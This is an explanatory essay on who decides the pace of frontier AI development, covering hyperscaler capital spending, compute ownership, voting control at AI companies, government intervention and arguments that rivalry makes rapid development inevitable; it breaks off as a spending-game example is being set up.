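# Who decides the pace of AI: investment, rivalry and whether rapid development is inevitable

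## What is being spent on AI, and what "inevitable" could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few organisations can make them. A company or division that trains such models is called a frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to much larger firms, and xAI has become part of SpaceX. China also has several frontier labs.

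The people who run American AI labs and their suppliers often say they have little choice about how fast they go. They argue that if they slowed down, a commercial rival or China would pass them. Others reply that a fairly small number of people choose the pace and could choose differently. Who is right matters to anyone who wants AI to arrive more slowly, whether for safety, jobs or any other reason.

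### Why money sets the pace

Training a frontier model and running it for users both take an enormous number of calculations. Compute is the computing capacity that does this work, and so far more compute has gone together with more capable models. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a guide from a research group that measures trends in AI, calls the growth of compute "a crucial ingredient in the improvement of AI capabilities". According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, a rate that compounds to nearly 1,500-fold in five years. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest ones, so the trend is less precise than these figures suggest. Training methods also improved over the same years, so chips do not account for all of the progress.

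Labs need compute for more than big training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half for inference, which means running the models for users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a lab with more chips can try more ideas and serve more customers, whose payments help buy the next chips.

Companies sign contracts for compute at this scale years ahead, because someone first has to order chips, secure electricity and put up buildings. S&P Global (2026) puts the capital cost of a data centre at $25–30 billion per gigawatt of power, and OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports, from Alphabet's call with investors, that Google's parent company had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Meta has agreed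 to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana from 2028 and 2029. How much compute exists in 2028 depends a good deal on what executives sign in 2026, so a change of mind today would take a while to have a visible effect.

### The size of the bill

Most of this money is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets. Here, those assets are mainly data centres, chips and power supply. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. In the United States, the term usually refers to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle.

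In late October 2026, four of them (all but Oracle) expected to spend a combined $720–740 billion over the calendar year. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, gives about $220 billion for Amazon and about $170 billion for Microsoft. Google expected $195–205 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald put the four companies' plans at roughly $640 billion in January, so they added at least $80 billion in nine months. In February, Fortune put the total at about $630 billion and compared it with Sweden's annual output.

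Estimates that include more companies are higher. TrendForce, a market-research firm, tracks nine cloud providers: the five American hyperscalers plus China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In May, TrendForce (2026) expected them to spend about $830 billion in 2026. By October, it had raised that forecast to $957 billion and expected more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

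The companies do not publish how much of this spending is for AI. Alphabet says only that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses. Its cloud division received $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter, and not all of the cloud spending was for AI. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* put AI's share at about 75% for the five American hyperscalers, but this was an early forecast, made when the firm expected them to spend $602 billion. If that share still holds, the four companies will spend around $550 billion on AI in 2026. The figure may well be higher, since AI is the main reason their spending plans grew.

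Spending is an imperfect measure of pace, though, because prices have jumped. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory chips will take 47% of the big cloud providers' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total capex growing by 50% in 2027. Those figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about a tenth in 2027. Similarly, the October forecast has capex more than doubling in 2026 while shipments of AI servers grow by 32%.

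Each new server does more work than the last, however, so compute still grows quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth rate is probably a better guide to how fast the industry is moving than headlines about capital spending.

### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

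Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Companies rarely say how many chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. It divides chip makers' revenue by average prices to get a total, then divides the chips among their owners. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has said that its largest four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half between the companies and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It then converts every chip into equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, by comparing their specified peak speeds. A Google TPUv7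 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100s. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China.

Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the hardware they depend on. They rent it, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI's ownership figures credit that compute to the landlord. The reverse happens inside Google, which owned the equivalent of about five million H100s but rents many of them out and needs others for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore makes a separate estimate of what each lab had at its disposal in December 2025:

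| Lab | Compute in use (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI based the OpenAI figure on the total power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, converting the gigawatts into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also describes a second method, which starts from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had.

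OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute, and the five labs together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The shares are uncertain mostly because it is unclear how many chips were running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs had 38% of them; if it takes six, about 12 million were running and the labs had roughly half. The rest went to smaller developers, to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

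A lab like Anthropic and its cloud provider together decide how much compute the lab gets, because the provider chooses to build and the lab commits to paying rent. Their budgets overlap, so adding them together would count the same chips twice. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

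### Three claims in one word

With this much money committed, it is easy to conclude that rapid AI development is inevitable. But people use that word for at least three different claims:

- Someone will build AI far more capable than today's at some time.
- Someone will build it about as soon as the present pace implies.
- No single person, company or state can change that pace.

Most of the dispute is about how fast AI develops and whether anyone can change that speed. People argue much less about whether far more capable AI will ever exist, and someone can be sure that it will while rejecting every other claim on the list.

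Even if AI computing capacity is bound to reach a certain level, the date can vary widely. The world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 23 months. If capacity only doubled each year, still very fast for any other industry, the same increase would take 40 months. The same chips would be built, but 17 months later. That delay could matter a lot to someone who thinks safety research or new laws need time to catch up.

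The present pace could also end without anyone choosing to end it. Microsoft's forecast for 2026 fell by $5 billion between July and October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A bigger obstacle is further out. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In a simple case from Epoch AI, the two start with 20%, grow a third faster than everyone else, and reach about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total does, and for them to keep quadrupling their compute each year, the industry would have to more than double its capex annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. In May 2026 it saw no guarantee that rapid capex growth would outlast the year. That slowdown has not arrived. In October Amazon said that it would spend "meaningfully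 more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase.

If spending keeps rising, that would bear out the claim about speed, but it would be almost no evidence about whether anyone could have changed the pace. The people who could slow it down might be powerless against their rivals, or they might prefer not to slow down, and capital spending would look the same from outside in either case.

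The claim that nobody can change the pace is also vague until someone says by how much. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, so if it stopped building, the effect would surely last longer than a week. Whether it lasted for years would depend on how much of the gap its rivals filled. Among states, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, which gives its government far more to regulate than any other has. Among individuals, a founder whom shareholders cannot outvote has more room to hold back than a chief executive whom they can dismiss. The claim is also only about actors on their own, so it could be true even if several could slow the pace by acting together.

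## Who decides how much is spent

In an American company, executives propose a large project, such as a data centre, and the board of directors approves it. Shareholders almost never vote on these projects, but they influence them indirectly by electing the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Anyone with more than half of the votes can usually choose the board, so a chief executive with a majority usually can't be dismissed against their will.

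### One data centre, from proposal to power supply

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is an example of how many people have to approve spending on AI. Management proposed the project, which at Meta means Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive. He could have dropped it without asking anyone.

Meta's lead independent director writes in the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, that the board "engaged actively with management" on AI infrastructure, including the deals that finance it. A majority of the directors could refuse an AI infrastructure project. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace all of them at the next annual meeting, so a refusal would last only as long as he accepted it.

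Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% of the campus and Meta 20%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment were expected to cost about $27 billion. PIMCO and other bond investors lent part of the money. Any of these investors could have declined, which might have made the project more expensive but probably would not have stopped it, since Meta's operating income in 2025 was $83 billion, about three times the cost.

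The $27 billion does not include the chips, which Meta buys separately. A chip maker with more orders than it can fill decides which customers wait, so it can delay a project like this one without refusing any orders.

Public officials could have blocked the plan to power the campus. Entergy, the local utility, needed permission from the Louisiana Public Service Commission to build three gas-fired plants for it. The five elected commissioners approved the plants four to one in August 2025, two months before Meta announced the financing. If two of the four had voted no, Meta would have had to get its electricity some other way.

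Most of these people could have vetoed Hyperion but not Meta's budget. Without Blue Owl or Louisiana, Meta could have looked for another investor or another state. Only Zuckerberg could have made a lasting cut to the company's spending. Even he would now find it harder to back out of Hyperion. Meta's first lease on the campus runs for only four years, but if Meta leaves early in the campus's life, it may have to compensate the investors for a fall in the property's value.

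### Who holds the votes

Zuckerberg's position comes from dual-class shares. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX all have Class A shares, with one vote each, and Class B shares, with ten. The founders hold most of the Class B shares, so they can control their company while owning a small part of it.

The percentages below for those three companies come from Meta's proxy statement, Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus for its share offering.

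| Company | Expected capex in 2026 | Largest holders of votes | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | No one near a majority | The board can dismiss the chief executive |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | Larry Page 27.4%, Sergey Brin 25.3% | No other shareholder, if the two agree |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | No one near a majority | The board can dismiss the chief executive |
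| Meta | $135–145 billion | Mark Zuckerberg 60.8% | No other shareholder |
| Oracle | $50 billion (year to May 2026) | Larry Ellison, about 40% | Other shareholders, if nearly all unite |
| SpaceX (xAI) | – | Elon Musk 82.4% | No other shareholder |
| OpenAI | Mostly rents | Its nonprofit foundation appoints the board | The foundation's directors |
| Anthropic | Mostly rents | Seven founders, 50.1% on most matters | A trust elects most of the board |

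Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has most of the votes. In May 2026, a proposal against the dual-class structure failed with 26.5% of the vote, according to CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, more than three-quarters of the other votes cast were in favour, based on Meta's (2026) count of the shares of each class represented at the meeting.

At Alphabet, Page and Brin together have 52.7% of the votes, although they own only about 11% of the voting shares. Together they could replace Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, who has less than 1% of the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide.

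Musk has the most secure control of anyone on the list. The holders of SpaceX's Class B shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, so he could lose his overall voting majority and still choose most of the directors. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, which put a frontier lab under this arrangement.

Commentary on these companies often misstates voting power. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, gives Page and Brin 90% of the votes at Alphabet. That figure probably comes from their 89% of the Class B shares, but Class A shares also carry votes. The 40% figure for Ellison is also from Renta. It can't reflect the same mistake, because Oracle has only one class of stock, but it is still approximate. Oracle's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives 2.88 billion shares in June 2026, so 40% would be about 1.15 billion. If all shareholders voted, Ellison's opponents would need five-sixths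 of the remaining shares to beat him. The last proxy statement before that report (Oracle, 2025) lists him as executive chair, so he also has a seat on the board.

Amazon and Microsoft each have one class of common stock, with one vote per share. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, is its largest individual shareholder but holds far less than half of the shares. The two companies' boards can therefore dismiss their chief executives, Andy Jassy at Amazon and Satya Nadella at Microsoft, more easily than Meta's board could dismiss Zuckerberg, whether for spending too little or too much.

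### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic spend mainly by promising to rent compute, and both have unusual arrangements meant to keep investors from having the last word.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for compute. According to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), outside investors would receive profits up to an agreed multiple of their money, and the nonprofit would get everything after that. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement and turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the corporation, and Microsoft received about 27%. Later funding rounds will have diluted both stakes.

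The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. One of its committees can also halt the release of a model on safety grounds, under the terms that Delaware's attorney general set for the restructuring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no controlling stake, so in principle the board could dismiss him for spending too much or too little. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

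Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, according to the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its stock-market listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each public share has one vote. A company called Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and six others, owns a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, is not one of the seven (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

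Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold enough Class B stock, but the Class F share keeps 50.1% however much of their own stock the Anthropic founders sell or give away. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Lichtenberg notes they can do without losing control. They lose it only if the number of founders in Founder LLC stays below three for 90 days.

The 50.1% covers general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders cannot pick the whole board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The Trust's members may not directly own Anthropic stock. *Anthropic's S-1*, written in June by Augment, which owns Anthropic stock, reports that the Trust has five members. Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, is one of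 them.

Boards approve contracts, so directors elected by the Trust could formally refuse a large compute deal that the founders wanted, though it is unclear how long the refusal would stand. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the Trust can check the founders mainly when they have lost the support of their staff.

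Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases for Anthropic in the filing. Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic's board turned against growth, it could refuse new contracts, but it would still have to honour existing ones, renegotiate them or find someone else to take the capacity.

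### Investors from outside

The labs could not have signed such contracts without other people's money, so their funders also help decide how much is spent. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with Oracle, SoftBank and MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. SoftBank is a Japanese investment group led by Masayoshi Son, and MGX is a fund backed by the state of Abu Dhabi. Gulf money has also gone to OpenAI's rivals, with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund investing in both Anthropic and xAI.

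Suppliers also invest in their customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $33 billion, according to Augment, and releases part of the money only when Anthropic reaches agreed milestones. Anthropic also rents much of its compute from Amazon. A supplier that both funds a lab and rents it compute can influence the lab's growth in both roles, but it would lose a customer if it used that influence to slow the lab down.

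Investors have the most power before they hand over their money. By October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Its listing the next month brought in about $81 billion more, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). For the next year or so, no single backer could stop Anthropic's spending just by refusing to invest again.

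Musk could outvote every other SpaceX shareholder, but the company had less freedom with the money from its own listing because it had already promised part of it to creditors. Fortune reported in June that more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds would go to repaying debt and buying radio spectrum, which left less than $18 billion for AI.

### When a government overrules a company

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls (government limits on selling goods or technology abroad) to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. None of the people with special votes at Anthropic could prevent this. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6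 at the government's request.

The formal policy is milder than these events suggest. At the start of June, before President Trump issued his executive order on AI, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said it might require companies to share new models with regulators before release. The order he issued later that month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, because companies now know what the Commerce Department can do if they decline to cooperate. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

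The withdrawal showed that Washington can take a model off the market very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that Washington can, or wants to, reduce spending. Mowshowitz's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $11.6 billion, or $2.4 billion over an average 19 days, and the two models brought in only part of that. The company could easily absorb such a loss. A year-long ban would be much harder to absorb, because customers' payments cover much of the rent.

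Companies can also challenge the government in court. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military supply chains. On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That case took months, while the June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, so an official who wants to delay one model may not need to win in court.

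### Why there are so few frontier developers

The simplest reason is cost. At S&P Global's price per gigawatt, the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost $48–57 billion to build. A new lab can rent capacity instead, but it has to persuade a cloud provider that it will be able to keep paying for years.

High costs of this kind may create a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose it costs F to train a model and c to answer each question. One firm that answers Q questions spends F + cQ. Two firms that split these questions spend 2F + cQ, because each has to train its own model, so the second firm looks more wasteful as F grows. Some legal scholars add that the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which makes the model better and attracts more users.

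Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute both claims. They argue that F is enormous only for the lab that goes first. Matching the best model six months later is cheap, because training methods keep improving and because, at the frontier, a small gain in capability takes a large increase in compute. They also argue that user data matters less than it did. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A lab needs well-built practice environments for this more than it needs a billion users.

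A lab that follows others can save in two ways, both of which depend on somebody else having gone first. One is to use better methods developed while it waited. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell to a third each year, a lab that waited six months would need 42% less, though training would still be expensive. The other is to skip experiments that someone else has already tried. This may save more, since experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

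The market's recent history mostly supports Goldstein and Salib. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra. In a ranking they examined, based on users' comparisons of two models' answers, OpenAI's model came first. It led Google's by 37 points, which meant users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. Customers had little reason to pay much more for one than for the other, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

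But only a few companies may set the pace even when competition for customers is fierce. Goldstein and Salib themselves name just three firms, and maybe xAI as a fourth, at the "bleeding edge". Followers do a lot to determine when a capability becomes cheap, but the leaders determine when it first exists, which takes spending that followers avoid. So the argument against a natural monopoly is a good reason to doubt that one company will end up charging whatever it likes, but it does little to show that many people control the frontier.

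New companies can enter the market. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. But very few people can spend that much, and Musk was already one of the richest people in the world.

Corporate law narrows the group further. Renta, writing for Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, describes states competing to please founders and early investors. Delaware, the traditional legal home of large American companies, changed its law in 2024 to let companies give early investors special rights over board decisions. In 2025, after Musk and Zuckerberg had threatened to move companies elsewhere, the state made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals in which insiders have a conflict of interest. Texas now lets companies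 bar shareholders who own only a little stock from bringing such lawsuits.

These changes affect self-dealing more than ordinary capital spending, which courts were already reluctant to second-guess. Shareholders who sued could wait years for a result. Oracle's shareholders accused Ellison of making the company overpay for NetSuite, a software firm in which he had a large stake, and he won after more than five years. If a lawsuit over a data centre took that long, the chips inside would be several generations old by the time it ended.

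Private ownership also excludes ordinary investors. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so they cannot put proposals to its annual meeting, as Meta's shareholders can at Meta's.

Boards remain the most obvious check on spending, but there are reasons to expect them to intervene rarely. Alphabet's audit committee oversees risks to infrastructure, particularly its reliability and capacity. Such a committee would quickly notice a shortage of capacity, whereas the risks of advancing AI too fast fall largely on people outside the company. Directors also depend on executives for forecasts of demand, and at a founder-controlled company they owe their seats to the founder. Still, when a board privately talks a chief executive out of a project, there is no public record, so outsiders cannot know how often this happens.

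### How many people would have to refuse?

Counting the people who decide how much is spent requires a rule for what share of the spending is large and another for whose refusal matters. TrendForce's forecast of $957 billion for nine cloud providers in 2026 is a reasonable starting total. Where founders hold a majority of the votes, the count below includes them and leaves out the chief executive they could replace. At Amazon and Microsoft, it includes the chief executive. It also treats Larry Ellison's 40% of Oracle as control in practice, and uses the $50 billion Oracle expected to spend in fiscal 2026.

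| Company's minimum share of the total | People whose refusal counts | Their companies' combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Nobody | 0% |
| 20% | 3: Page, Brin, Jassy | 44% |
| 10% | 5: also Zuckerberg, Nadella | 76% |
| 5% | 6: also Ellison | 82% |

Jassy and Nadella could refuse only until their boards replaced them. A stricter count, limited to people whom no other shareholder could outvote, includes only Zuckerberg, and Page and Brin acting together. Those three control 36% of the total, or about $340 billion. A looser count would add Pichai, because as chief executive he could slow Alphabet down by delaying before the founders intervened.

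The table leaves out labs that rent their compute, to avoid counting the same money twice. Compute is a better measure for them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute, Anthropic roughly 7–10% and xAI 4–5%. Altman qualifies at a threshold of 10%, Amodei at 5% and Musk only at about 4%. With a threshold of 4% for everyone, nine people qualify, or ten with Pichai.

Counting directors would make the number much larger. Meta and Alphabet have 22 between them, 18 of whom are not already counted. But the rest of the board can outvote a single director, so a majority would have to act together to decide spending, and the founders of both companies could then replace them.

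If the threshold is control over half the world's AI spending, no executive or founder comes close to meeting it. The US president might, because most of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States. He would need legal powers that held up in court, and so far his administration has used its powers to hold back particular models but has not interfered with the building of new compute.

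## The view that competition leaves no real choice

Mark Zuckerberg could cut Meta's AI spending tomorrow, and no other shareholder could stop him. On one view, this would barely change the pace of AI, because Meta would fall behind and a rival would build what Meta hadn't. It would then hardly matter who held his job, since anyone in it would have to sign much the same contracts.

### How rivals narrow the options

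Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, worked out a general version of this view in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops along its own path and people's choices do little to change it. He restated the theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

Dafoe says that technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his theory, every group can ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and gains an advantage, such as cheaper goods or better weapons. The others must then adopt it too, or they gradually lose resources to the group that did. Eventually, most of the remaining groups are adopters, whatever they would have preferred.

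Rivals rarely have to conquer or bankrupt anyone for competitive pressure to work. People see the danger coming and adapt in advance, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. That could explain why executives worry so much about rivals even though giant technology companies seldom fail. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because a chief executive might sign the same contract out of fear of losing or love of winning. Dafoe concedes that a critic could attribute such behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

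Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, its rulers gave up firearms for roughly 200 years, until Americans arrived in steamships in 1853 and demanded trade. Within decades, Japan had industrialised. Dafoe concludes that Japan could refuse modern weapons only as long as stronger countries chose to leave it alone.

Dafoe doesn't think that competition settles everything. How much it settles depends most on the scale being studied. Researchers who study particular inventors and meetings usually find people making real choices, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems able to alter. Dafoe thinks both can be right, just as the wind explains ripples and the moon explains tides. The strength of competition matters too, and he says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He moved to DeepMind partly because he believes that the ideas and character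 of the people present matter a great deal at pivotal moments.

The theory is therefore strongest over generations, whereas the dispute about AI is mostly about years. Japan's refusal lasted two centuries before it failed. If the theory is consistent with a delay that long, it can't rule out a delay of a year or two in AI.

Dafoe also has an argument about shorter periods. The main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once they were, any doctoral student could try the ideas, so someone was likely to succeed soon. This is a plausible account of the past, but it fits frontier models less well, because few people can afford to train one. The argument implies that a capability will arrive by the time many people can pay for it, which might be years after the richest companies could first afford it.

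### Two centuries of technology adoption

The best statistical evidence for the theory's claims about states comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

The argument starts with a government under pressure from both the people who would gain from a new technology and those who would lose. The technology would also make the country stronger in disputes with other states. If one side in a dispute is far stronger, the weaker one backs down, and a little extra strength changes nothing. If the two are closely matched, both may stand firm, and a little extra strength could decide the outcome. So we would expect governments to be more willing to overrule opponents of a new technology when power is spread more evenly among states.

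To test this, Milner and Solstad collected more than 80,000 observations of how fast the use of 20 technologies grew, among them railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured each state's power by its share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. Their index of concentration is

√[(Σp² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

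where p is a state's share of power and n is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything.

When the index fell by one standard deviation from its average, from 0.28 to 0.24, adoption sped up from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. That cuts the time it takes for the use of a technology to double from about 17 years to about 13. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The link grew about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

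Sweden's railways show how competitive pressure can work. For more than 25 years, Parliament refused to fund railways, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Private attempts to build them failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away. Parliament soon approved large public investments, and Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railway spending accounted for almost 15% of government revenue.

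This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of technology, but much weaker evidence about frontier AI. Frontier labs are trying to make something new, while Milner and Solstad studied adoption and found no link between concentration and how quickly people invented these 20 technologies. Their statistical model also explains only about 9% of the variation across countries, technologies and years, so governments under similar pressure still behaved very differently.

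Their theory even gives a reason to expect less pressure at the frontier of AI, where there are only a few leading developers. They suggest that a few dominant powers can coordinate more easily to slow the spread of a technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. They also cite research that found firms adopt technology faster in industries that aren't dominated by a few companies.

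### What executives say about rivals

The best-known commercial version of the argument comes from Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, an analyst asked him whether the big cloud companies might have built too much by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." He said any surplus data centres would stay useful for years across Google's businesses, while failing to invest "to be at the front" could do much more damage.

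Alphabet was then spending about $13 billion a quarter, and its plans for 2026 come to about four times that rate. Pichai's reasoning could support either figure, since it sets no obvious limit on spending. It would justify the next $10 billion only if that extra money made a difference to Google's position.

Zuckerberg made a similar argument in September 2025 on a podcast with the journalist Alex Heath. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quotes him as saying that AI was quite possibly a bubble and that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He worried that Meta might build too slowly and miss superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people. $200 billion is about two and a half years of Meta's operating income at its 2025 level. Meta had promised to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028,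 though Fortune (2025) notes that this includes hiring and other domestic operations.

Both men were choosing between two risks, which is a weaker constraint than having no choice. In Dafoe's theory, a group that declines a useful technology eventually loses the resources it needs to survive. Meta depends on advertising, and its revenue grew 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Zuckerberg could argue that better AI keeps the advertising business growing. But it's doubtful that Meta would collapse if it built its data centres two years later, and more likely that it would lose its chance to lead in AI.

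By 2026, executives were also citing customer demand. On Alphabet's *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, and he credited strong demand for AI infrastructure and other AI products. Demand is a different reason from fear of rivals, because a company with paying customers waiting would want to build more data centres even if it had no competitors.

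It's hard to tell these motives apart by looking at budgets. Between January and July 2026, the four biggest American spenders all raised their plans for the year. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon and Google each added $20 billion, Meta added $10–15 billion, and Microsoft added up to $35 billion to what he had estimated in January. Companies racing each other would do this, but so would companies that all had more customers than they expected or all had to pay more for memory chips.

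Meta's shareholders were not obviously demanding more spending. The company's capital spending nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow, the cash its operations generate minus capital spending, turned negative. Its shares fell sharply the day after it reported these results, and Phillips (2026) writes in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that investors seemed to be growing wary of such spending. If Zuckerberg felt forced to spend, the pressure probably came from rivals.

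### A spending game

A simple example shows how rivalry could trap two companies that would both prefer to spend less. Suppose that two firms compete for a market worth 600, and each can spend either 100 or 200. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally. If one spends more, it takes 80%. Each cell gives firm A's profit, then firm B's:

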